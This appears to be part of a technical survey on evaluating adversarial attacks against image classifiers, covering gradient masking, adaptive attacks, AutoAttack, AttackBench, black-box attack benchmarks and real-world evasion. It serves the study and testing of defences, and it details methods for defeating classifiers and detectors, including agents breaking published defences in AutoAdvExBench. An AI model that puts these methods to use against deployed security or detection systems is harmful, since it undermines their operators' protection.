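A defence that randomly changes the image or the network for every query produces random gradients. A step that helps with one random choice may not help with the next, so evaluators average the gradient over many choices, a technique called *expectation over transformation* (EOT). One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its accuracy was 32.8% when its developers attacked it with a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. They considered a broader attack computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues ran one with EOT and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

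An attack on a randomised defence has to average over the randomness at every step. The original evaluation of Mixup Inference, a defence that blends each input with random other images, instead averaged the finished perturbations from several weak attacks, and the defence kept about 57% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in each gradient computation, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the undefended model's 42.5%.

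Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when the defence performs a long computation, such as a loop that cleans the image before classification. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Fifty factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 give over 600 million. Evaluators can avoid differentiating the loop by using BPDA or by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

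Masking can also occur without any of these design features. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in a fully differentiable model with no component that obviously breaks the gradient. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), classifiers trained to read ballots made such confident predictions that rounding errors reduced their gradients to zero. A modified version of the difference of logits ratio, the loss that Auto-PGD uses, solved this problem.

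### How many defences failed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Broken | 0% |
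| Input transformations | Broken, in some cases also random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Broken | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | 15% |

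The rows use different datasets and perturbation limits, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The count of seven is slightly too high because it includes local intrinsic dimensionality, a method for detecting adversarial examples that its developers did not intend as a defence. The method missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker ignored the detector.

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 newer defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, even though almost all of the developers had tried attacks designed for their own defence. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of about 8/255, except where noted.

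| Defence | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity, ε = 0.01 | 48% | 0% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, integrated classifier | 30% | 11% |
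| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative classifier | 55% | 37% |

"Circumvented" here means that accuracy fell well below the level originally claimed, not necessarily to zero. Some of these models remained moderately robust, although adversarial training alone would have achieved higher accuracy than ME-Net's 32%.

Some attacks failed because they were stopped too early, not because of gradient masking. The ensemble-diversity defence looked robust because its developers stopped their attacks after 10 steps. With 250 larger steps, PGD reduced its accuracy from 48% to 10%, and repeated runs plus a second attack reduced it to zero.

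k-Winners-Take-All was designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change in the image can switch a different set of outputs on. The loss consists of small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each step to find the slope across many plateaus. (They describe this as a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from queries, although their printed formula averages the model's own gradients.)

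The result was far worse than the roughly 50% that adversarial training alone achieves. Adversarial training relies on an attack to supply its examples, so if gradient masking defeats that attack, the model never learns to resist a stronger one.

### Warning signs of a failed evaluation

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist:

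- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** A white-box attacker has all the information that a black-box attacker has, so a white-box attack should do at least as well. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against its developers' white-box attack, but only 67% against examples transferred from another model.
- **A very large budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero.** With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace the image with one from another class. The error-correcting defence kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same grey. Its developers cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence *against* masking, but the curve should have reached the level of guessing or below.
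- **One step beats many.** An iterative attack can take the same step as a one-step attack and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck in a local optimum, or its step size is wrong.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** A useful gradient should lead to these examples much faster than chance.
- **A larger ε doesn't increase the success rate.** Every perturbation allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so a good attack should succeed at least as often.

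A substitute model can expose gradient masking especially well if it copies the target but omits the component that causes the masking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that combines predictions from several layers and noisy image resolutions. On CIFAR-10, it kept 61.8% accuracy against AutoAttack and 54.0% against 500-step PGD. They then attacked a copy that averaged the predictions instead of using the defence's own combination rule. The resulting adversarial examples reduced the original defence's accuracy to 32.6%. EOT and further adjustments reduced it to 11.3%.

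Ordinary transfer attacks are a weaker check. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of, say, 40% robust accuracy. Score-based and decision-based attacks also do poorly against randomised defences. A failed black-box attack is therefore little evidence that a defence works.

The five signs can miss masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Researchers still use the signs as evidence. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues against masking partly because white-box attacks had an effect and transfer attacks had almost none, but it leaves a full AutoAttack evaluation to future work. *Keep It Real* (2025) checked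 more directly by replacing the gradient of a compression-based defence with random noise. The results were similar, which suggests that the original gradient had given the attack little useful information.

### Testing the attack

Evaluators can also look for faults in the attack itself. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six automatic checks.

| Indicator | What it detects | Remedy |
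|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average within a tiny distance | Average over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that fails | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving in the last 10 steps | More steps or larger ones |
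| Transfer failure | The example fools the substitute but not the defended model | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The silent success indicator revealed a fault in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last point it tried, even when an earlier one had fooled the model. This fault affected 23% of the images in one evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All. Fixing the faults that the indicators found reduced k-Winners-Take-All's accuracy under attack from 67% to 9%, and defensive distillation's from 95% to 1%.

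Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six newer defended models, and the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of the ten images they checked for each. This casts doubt on the measured robustness, but they did not produce a stronger attack to show that it was too high. They caution that a stronger attack can exist even when an evaluation raises no warnings. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses a simpler check and flags a model if Square Attack lowers its accuracy further than the gradient attacks do.

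Another test checks whether the attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. The evaluator retrains the model's last layer so that every test input has one nearby, then runs the attack on the altered model. When Zhang and colleagues did this with the original evaluation code for "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", the attack passed only 60% of the tests.

Bugs can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues' first version ran several attacks in sequence and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the final perturbations were up to ten times larger than allowed. They now save the adversarial examples and check them against the original images with a separate program.

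In 2025, Cinà and colleagues warned that public libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, which can introduce bugs or weaken the attack without anyone noticing. Their AttackBench runs 102 attacks on the same nine networks with the same query budget, and keeps the best perturbation each attack finds. It compares gradient attacks only with one another, so it could miss a model's weakness if gradient masking causes all of them to fail.

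### Why white-box access includes the defence

A defence that filters images or rejects suspicious ones is part of the system that the attacker has to fool. An attack that ignores the defence targets a different model and may not transfer to the full system. Athalye and colleagues therefore give the white-box attacker full access to both the classifier and the defence. If the defence is randomised, the attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome of each draw.

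An evaluator designs an *adaptive attack* for a particular defence after the defender has fixed every detail of it, and designs a new one if the defender changes anything. A defence that has not been tested this way may only detect features specific to existing attacks. One detector relied on the fact that PGD produces unusually confident examples, while Carlini and Wagner's attack produces examples unusually close to the decision boundary. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for images whose logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class, averaging over the detector's random noise, it caught none of them.

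Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Many developers reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

That conclusion now looks too strong. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of published defences and asked them to write working attacks. In the March 2025 preprint, the best agent broke 21% of these real-world defences. In the later conference version, a group of agents together broke 37%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30%. Those models are more than a year old, so current ones may well do better. The agents broke 87% of a separate set of defences that researchers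 had rewritten as teaching exercises, so much of the remaining difficulty seems to come from working with messy research code.

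## Which attacks find the smallest changes when compared on equal terms?

With equal computing budgets, the attack that finds the smallest changes depends on the norm. In AttackBench, the white-box benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero was clearly best for L0, versions of Auto-PGD led for L∞, and several attacks were close for L1 and L2. No attack found the smallest known perturbation for every image, so combining attacks can do better than using any single one. Among black-box attacks, those that also use a substitute model need the fewest queries.

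### Why published numbers are hard to compare

Results for the same attack on the same dataset can differ widely between papers, as they did for DeepFool on CIFAR-10 between Carlini and Wagner's paper and Rony et al.'s. The choice of network and the details of the code can both cause such gaps.

Papers also report different quantities. One may give the success rate at ε = 8/255 and another the median distance, which is the ε at which half of the attacks succeed. Both are points on the curve of success rate against ε, but a reader can't work out one from the other.

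Giving every attack the same number of steps doesn't equalise computation either. A step of DDN takes one forward and one backward pass, but other attacks restart several times or repeat the whole optimisation for each value of a constant. Cinà and colleagues argue that comparisons without a common limit favour the attacks that use the most computation.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For testing defences, the usual remedy is to run one fixed set of attacks on every model. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for this purpose in 2020. It has four parts, none of which needs tuning:

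- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy**, untargeted, with one run of 100 iterations.
- **Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio**, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack, aimed at the same nine classes. Like DeepFool, it uses a linear approximation of the decision boundary and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses it.
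- **Square Attack**, with 5,000 queries.

The classifier counts as fooled on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. FAB also has an untargeted version, but it needs the gradient of every class's output at every step, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

AutoAttack's four parts fail on different models. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.5%, while the targeted version reduced it to 0%. Against k-Winners-Take-All, FAB did not fool the model on any image. Targeted Auto-PGD left 32.3% accuracy, Square Attack left 20.4%, and all four together left 18.5%.

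Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models that had no random component. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than a result that had taken 180 restarts of PGD.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack. An attack designed for a particular defence can be stronger. The one that Tramèr and colleagues designed for k-Winners-Take-All reduced that defence's accuracy to 0.16%.

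RobustBench ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with one value of ε per norm. On CIFAR-10, ε is 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. By 2022 the leaderboard included more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and it showed the best known estimate of robust accuracy next to AutoAttack's. Using the same attacks for every model makes the ranking fairer, but a high score may still mean that AutoAttack is weak against that model.

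The number of passes AutoAttack makes depends on the model, because it stops on an image once one of its component attacks succeeds. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, the L∞ version averaged 192 passes per image on a model with no robustness and 6,691 on one of the most robust.

| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | White-box; one of its four parts needs only scores | L∞ or L2, with an L1 version; fixed budget | Untargeted | One image and its label | About 200 to 7,000 passes per image on average, depending on the model |

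### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench compares attacks on a fixed set of models, whereas RobustBench holds the attack fixed and compares models. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around each model counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so further steps achieve nothing.

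For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, the benchmark runs the attack at ten values of ε to search for the smallest one that works. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each has about 100 gradient steps.

The distances found for all the images give a *robustness curve*, which shows robust accuracy at every ε. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner and so leaves a smaller area under it. As a reference, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack found for each image and draw the curve for those. Let A be the area under the attack's curve and A* the area under the reference curve, both measured up to the point ε₀ where the reference curve reaches zero. With ρ₀ as the accuracy on clean images, the *optimality score* is

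$$\frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}$$

The smallest known distances for the five images from the first section were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The model classifies all five correctly, so ρ₀ is 1, ε₀ is 0.9 and A* is the average distance, 0.36. If an attack finds distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, the last counts only up to 0.9, so A is 0.42 and the score is 0.48/0.54, or 89%.

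One hard image can change the scale of the score. If the fifth image had needed a distance of 3 and the attack had found a change of that size, the score would be 97%, with the other four results unchanged. A two-point difference may therefore matter much more on one model than on another.

A score of 100% means that no other attack in the pool did better on any image. A smaller perturbation may still exist, and if a new attack finds one, the scores of the older attacks fall.

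### The leaders in each norm

The table gives average scores over five CIFAR-10 models, four of them defended, and the leading attacks on four ImageNet models. PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) adjusts the balance between keeping the change small and causing a misclassification as it runs. Targeted Auto-PGD targets several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

| Norm | Best three on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
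|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3%, VFGA 80.2% | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD 93.2%, L1 Auto-PGD 90.9%, FMN about 90% | Auto-PGD, just ahead of PDPGD |
| L2 | DDN 92.9%, Auto-PGD 92.9%, targeted Auto-PGD 92.2% | DDN |
| L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%, Auto-PGD 97.5%, basic iterative method 94.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD |

σ-zero's large lead comes from a small field. Cinà and colleagues ran six implementations for L0 and 42 for L2, and the L0 results don't include the Brendel and Bethge attack, which had been σ-zero's closest rival in its own paper. VFGA, a fast L0 attack, averaged only 388 forward and 18 backward passes on CIFAR-10, but it fooled the ImageNet models on just 64% of images.

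The 2016 basic iterative method did surprisingly well under L∞. Much of its weakness in practice may come from running it at a single ε with few steps.

Older minimum-norm attacks did worse. The best implementation of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack scored 96% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, close to DDN's 98%, but averaged about 82% over the five models. The limit of 2,000 passes disadvantaged this attack, which used tens of thousands of gradients per image in earlier tests. DeepFool averaged 40.6% under L2, but it used only about 160 passes on the undefended network.

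A single model can greatly change an attack's average. Under L2, FAB scored between 86% and 97% on four of the CIFAR-10 models but 1.2% on k-Winners-Take-All, where the gradients are misleading. FAB's average is outside the top five, but without that model it would be 94.0%, higher than Auto-PGD's 92.9%.

Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so the length of a step doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. None of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size, and momentum and optimisers like Adam were less common. The comparison didn't test each feature in a controlled way, so it doesn't show how much any one of them helps.

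### One attack, several implementations

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. The poor version of Auto-PGD mentioned earlier came from a library that restarts the attack five times by default. The restarts used up the passes before the search could reach smaller values of ε.

Even an attack's original code can perform poorly with its default settings. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code scored 36.2% under L2 and 39.1% under L∞, while the AdvLib library's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. The original runs used cross-entropy as the loss, and the AdvLib runs used the difference of logits ratio. For Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, five libraries' average scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 65% to 82%.

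Some of the problems were bugs. DeepFool in one library crashed on certain labels, and the L0 version of FMN in another library crashed during the projection. TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD scored 98.5% under L∞ when it attacked images one at a time, but in batches it stopped after a single forward pass without computing a gradient.

AttackBench still gives those aborted batch runs scores of 56% to 66% under L∞, although the formula should give 0 to an attack that never succeeds. The scores of attacks with very low success rates therefore look too high, but this doesn't affect the top-ranked attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image.

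### Choosing a combination for a set budget

No attack reached 100%, so it is useful to know which attacks work best together. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues studied this with 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and 1,000 images for each. They used 17 of the models to choose the combinations and the other 13 to test them.

Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts ε for each image during the run, as FMN does. They also included runs aimed at each of nine wrong classes and, for most of the attacks, restarts from five random points. Each run could use at most 1,000 passes.

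They built each combination greedily, starting with no attacks and repeatedly giving more passes to whichever run raised the average optimality score most per extra pass. They recorded the result at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, so each larger combination extends the smaller one. The table gives the total passes for each attack, including restarts and targeted runs.

| Norm | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
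|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 3,200; PDPGD 600; FMN 200 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| L1 | Auto-PGD 2,900; PDPGD 800; FMN 300 | Auto-PGD 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
| L2 | Auto-PGD 1,600; PDGD 1,400; ALMA 1,000 | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; Auto-PGD 2,900 |
| L∞ | Auto-PGD 3,200; FMN 800 | Auto-PGD 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

(PDGD is a close relative of PDPGD. ALMA uses an augmented Lagrangian, another way of adjusting the weight on misclassification during the run.)

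DDN led AttackBench under L2, yet it appears in none of these combinations. A strong attack adds little to a combination if the other attacks already do well on the same images. The choice of models probably matters too. In AttackBench, ALMA beat DDN on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and on a recent adversarially trained one, but a score of 37.6% on k-Winners-Take-All lowered its average.

Scionis and colleagues then compared the 12,000-pass combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 models they had set aside, using both the whole robustness curve and robust accuracy at the usual ε.

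| Norm | Average score, AutoAttack | Average score, combination | As good or better over the whole curve | As good or better at the usual ε | Average gain at the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| L2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The improvement is clearest under L2. On one ImageNet model at ε = 3, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3% and the combination reduced it to 15.5%. Even the 4,000-pass version matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the usual ε.

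Under L∞, the two are practically tied. AutoAttack does not produce a curve itself, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε per model and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, they understate AutoAttack's performance, and the L∞ differences are small enough for this to matter. At the usual ε, where no such approximation is needed, AutoAttack was slightly ahead.

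AutoAttack also needed less computation at a single ε, averaging at most about 7,000 passes on these models. An evaluator who needs only one L∞ figure has little reason to switch to the combinations. They are more useful for measuring a whole curve, or for L0, which AutoAttack doesn't cover. On L0 they scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the 13 models, though these scores are relative only to the attacks in their own pool.

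The pool also contains only gradient attacks. AutoAttack includes Square Attack to catch models with masked gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their combinations don't evaluate such models faithfully.

### How the ranking of defences changes with ε

The robustness curves of two models can cross, so which model is more robust can depend on the ε used to compare them. On CIFAR-10 under L2, one model trained for L∞ robustness kept 71.1% accuracy at ε = 0.5, compared with 58.9% for a model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. At larger values of ε, the second model was more accurate.

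Model rankings often changed with ε. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by AutoAttack's results at ten values of ε, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under L∞.

To rank defences without choosing an ε, they compare the area under each model's curve with that of an imaginary best defence, which is as hard to fool on each image as the most robust model for that image. On this measure the two CIFAR-10 models above are almost equal, at 59.5% and 60.4%. The ranking still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under L∞ came 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2.

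An evaluator can sometimes reject a defence early, because extra passes can only lower a model's curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, the new model will finish lower in the benchmark. The new model may not be less robust, though, because a stronger attack could still lower the older model's curve.

### Black-box attacks on equal terms

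BlackboxBench is the corresponding comparison for black-box attacks, but its query budgets are not directly comparable with those above. AttackBench and Scionis and colleagues count forward and backward passes. For score-based and decision-based attacks, BlackboxBench counts images submitted to the target. For transfer attacks, which send no queries to the target, Zheng and colleagues use "query budget" to mean the number of iterations on the substitute.

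In BlackboxBench, score-based and transfer attacks have a fixed perturbation limit, so the benchmark reports how often they succeed rather than the smallest changes they can find. For score-based attacks, it also reports how many queries they need. Only for decision-based attacks does it also track how quickly the perturbation shrinks.

| Type | Number tested | Best overall | Best without a substitute model |
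|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | 16 | MCG, with PRGF close behind | Square Attack and SignHunter, by different methods |
| Decision-based | 13 | CISA | RayS among random searches |
| Transfer | 30 | SIA (untargeted), Bayesian Attack (targeted) | Not applicable |

In Zheng and colleagues' test of untargeted L∞ attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, CISA reduced the perturbation fastest over the first queries. RayS also reached small perturbations in few queries, while OPT and Sign-OPT still had large ones after many. These results agree with the RayS paper's, but the test isn't fair to attacks designed mainly for L2, because Zheng and colleagues ran most of the attacks under both norms regardless of which norm each was designed for.

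The query counts include only submissions to the target, so they exclude the work that some score-based attacks do on a substitute model. The advantage of using a substitute is also limited. With an L∞ limit of 1/255, the highest success rate for any score-based attack was 31% of images, which Square Attack reached without a substitute. At 32/255, every attack except NES reached 100%.

Some attacks worked much better than others against defended models. In targeted L∞ tests on defended ImageNet models, RayS and SFA (another random search) succeeded on more than 70% of images, while OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. MCG had the highest success rate among the score-based attacks, only 10% to 15% below its rate on an undefended ResNet-50.

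Among transfer attacks, SIA applies many different transformations to one image, and Bayesian Attack samples many variants of the substitute's weights. Zheng and colleagues also tested 98 pairs of transfer attacks. The strongest pair, SIA with an ensemble of substitutes, fooled the targets on 78.5% of images on average. Combining SIA with Bayesian Attack was less effective, possibly because the sampled variants perform poorly on heavily transformed images.

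The choice of test images seems to matter little for these results. Zheng and colleagues repeated the ImageNet tests on five random sets of 1,000 images, and the order of the attacks stayed the same. The choice of attacks matters more, because BlackboxBench covers only methods published up to 2023. It doesn't include OPS, which led the 2026 transfer benchmark, or newer label-only attacks such as ARS-OPT.

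## How well do the categories describe real attackers?

The usual categories describe published attacks well, but they leave out much of what determines whether an attack works in practice. The labels "white-box" and "black-box" don't specify what data the attacker has, and a norm can't measure whether an altered program still runs. In documented cases of real evasion, attackers mostly used simple tricks such as cropping or blurring an image.

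### Four dimensions of a black-box attack

In their survey *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by four aspects of the attacker's position:

- Query access: whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final input. Someone who sends malware to a company usually can't test it on the company's scanner first. Someone who has the target on their own hardware, in an encrypted enclave that hides the parameters, can query it without limit.
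- Feedback: whether a query returns only a label, the confidence scores of the k most likely classes ("top-k"), or every score.
- Data quality: whether the attacker's data overlap completely, partly or not at all with the target's training data.
- Data quantity: whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

The table shows which combinations had at least one published attack by 2023. Attacks that use no data of their own, or only a pretrained model, count as having little data.

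| Attacker's data | No queries | Labels only | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, little data | yes | yes | one attack | yes |
| No overlap, plenty of data | none | none | none | none |
| Partial overlap, little data | yes | none | none | yes |
| Partial overlap, plenty of data | none | none | none | none |
| Complete overlap, little data | yes | yes | none | yes |
| Complete overlap, plenty of data | yes | yes | none | yes |

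Half of the 24 combinations are empty, including some of the most realistic. For example, someone attacking a private classifier of medical images can easily download ImageNet, a large dataset with little or no overlap with the classifier's training data. Commercial services also tend to return only the top few scores. Google's Cloud Vision service has tens of thousands of labels, so a full list of scores would be useless to ordinary customers.

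An empty cell means that nobody had designed an attack to use the extra data or scores that such an attacker has. The attacker can still run an attack that doesn't need them.

### Attacks that waste what the attacker knows

Suya and colleagues tried to fill one of the gaps by adapting Square Attack to an interface that returns only the top class and its score. They ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. Their version clearly outperformed the top-k version of NES, the only earlier attack for this setting. But it mostly did worse than SignFlip, a label-only attack that keeps the image in the target class throughout and does not use the score.

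More information should never make a well-designed attack do worse, so the result reflects immature methods rather than the value of the score. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of images, while attacks that use every score succeeded on nearly all of them. An attacker who sees one score per query should have a success rate between these two.

Researchers can also make a new attack look good by comparing it with attacks that use less information. ODS-RGF, which uses four substitute models to choose its directions, needed about half as many queries as Square Attack, which uses no substitute models. Suya and colleagues combined Square Attack with the same four models in the simplest way they could, first trying a transfer attack on every image and then running Square Attack only on the images where the transfer had failed.

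| Attack | Substitutes | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | four | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. The idea behind it is older than ODS-RGF, so researchers could have made the comparison when ODS-RGF came out.

Transfer attacks have a similar problem with computing time. Researchers usually run them for a fixed number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks, but an attacker cares about how long the attack takes. In a targeted attack on DenseNet-201 with two variants of the basic iterative method, MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind SMI-FGSM after 100 steps. But MIDI-FGSM runs nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch. With enough steps, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20%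 to nearly 80%.

More steps don't always help, and the attacker can't easily tell when to stop. In these tests, the attacks fooled the substitutes on every image almost at once, long before success on the target levelled off. The loss on the substitutes was no better a guide. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, it kept improving after success on the target peaked at about ten steps.

### Gray-box attackers and inconsistent labels

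*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that research on evasion has drifted away from what attackers do. One of its criticisms is that papers use terms for attacker knowledge inconsistently. It quotes a paper whose "white-box" attacker knows the architecture and parameters but not the training data, and another that calls an attacker with nearly the same knowledge "gray-box". Its examples of "black-box" attackers include one with no data for training a substitute and one with pretrained models for the same task.

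The boundary between gray-box and black-box attacks is also unclear. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, count score-based attacks as gray-box and only decision-based attacks as black-box. ZOO, a score-based attack, is therefore gray-box in their survey but black-box in most others. Listing what the attacker has is more reliable than using any of these labels.

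Gray-box knowledge matters most when a system turns raw data into features before classifying them. Vassilev and colleagues give cybersecurity, finance and healthcare as examples. An attacker in these fields may know the system's features but not its weights, as in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment with 100 files. Vassilev and colleagues also cite researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training a "shadow" model and applying what they learned from it to the real system.

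Some attackers receive feedback that fits none of Suya and colleagues' categories. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) considers attackers who watch a network intrusion detector's response times and resource use to infer how it reacts. Others may get no usable feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The upper layers block attacks that work at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision depends on several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which input caused it.

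### Effort that query counts leave out

Query counts are a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and web pages, not on an attack algorithm.

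An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. But only three of them gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

Some costs also arise only once, such as paying for the queries used to train a substitute model. According to Suya and colleagues, DiSGUIDE, a method for copying a model without its training data, needs at least 4 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. At the Clarifai price quoted earlier, $2.40 per 1,000 queries, 4 million would cost about $9,600. This is far too much for one image but might be reasonable for an attacker who plans to submit thousands.

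### Why a small norm is not the same as an invisible change

Norms measure the difference between images pixel by pixel, which isn't how people compare them. If an MNIST 1 is a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall, moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 white, an L2 change of √40, or about 6.3. The digit is still a 1, and hardly anyone would notice the move. Adding a horizontal bar of six white pixels at the top is an L2 change of only 2.4, but it can turn the 1 into a 7. The move is also larger than the bar in L0 and L1, and the two changes are equal in L∞.

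A norm limit can therefore exclude changes that an attacker could safely make and allow others that defeat the attack's purpose by altering what a person sees. Few perturbations within the small limits common in research have that effect, but a limit of any size still excludes some safe changes.

An attacker may not need to hide the change. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. Both changes are easy to see, but people may take them for ordinary glasses or graffiti.

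A perturbation meant to be invisible may also have to meet other requirements. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, test whether black-box perturbations survive image compression and escape both automatic detection and human inspection. They find that existing attacks tend to do well on one of these tests at the expense of the others. Their attack, ECLIPSE, blurs its gradient estimates and uses a substitute model to get a better balance.

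### Inputs that still have to work

With an image, the attacker can change any pixel to any valid value and still have an image. Most other inputs are less forgiving. A more general way to write the attack problem replaces the norm limit with a set A(x), which contains every input that the attacker could build from x and that would still serve their purpose:

$$\min_{x'}\ g(x') \quad \text{subject to}\quad x'\in A(x)$$

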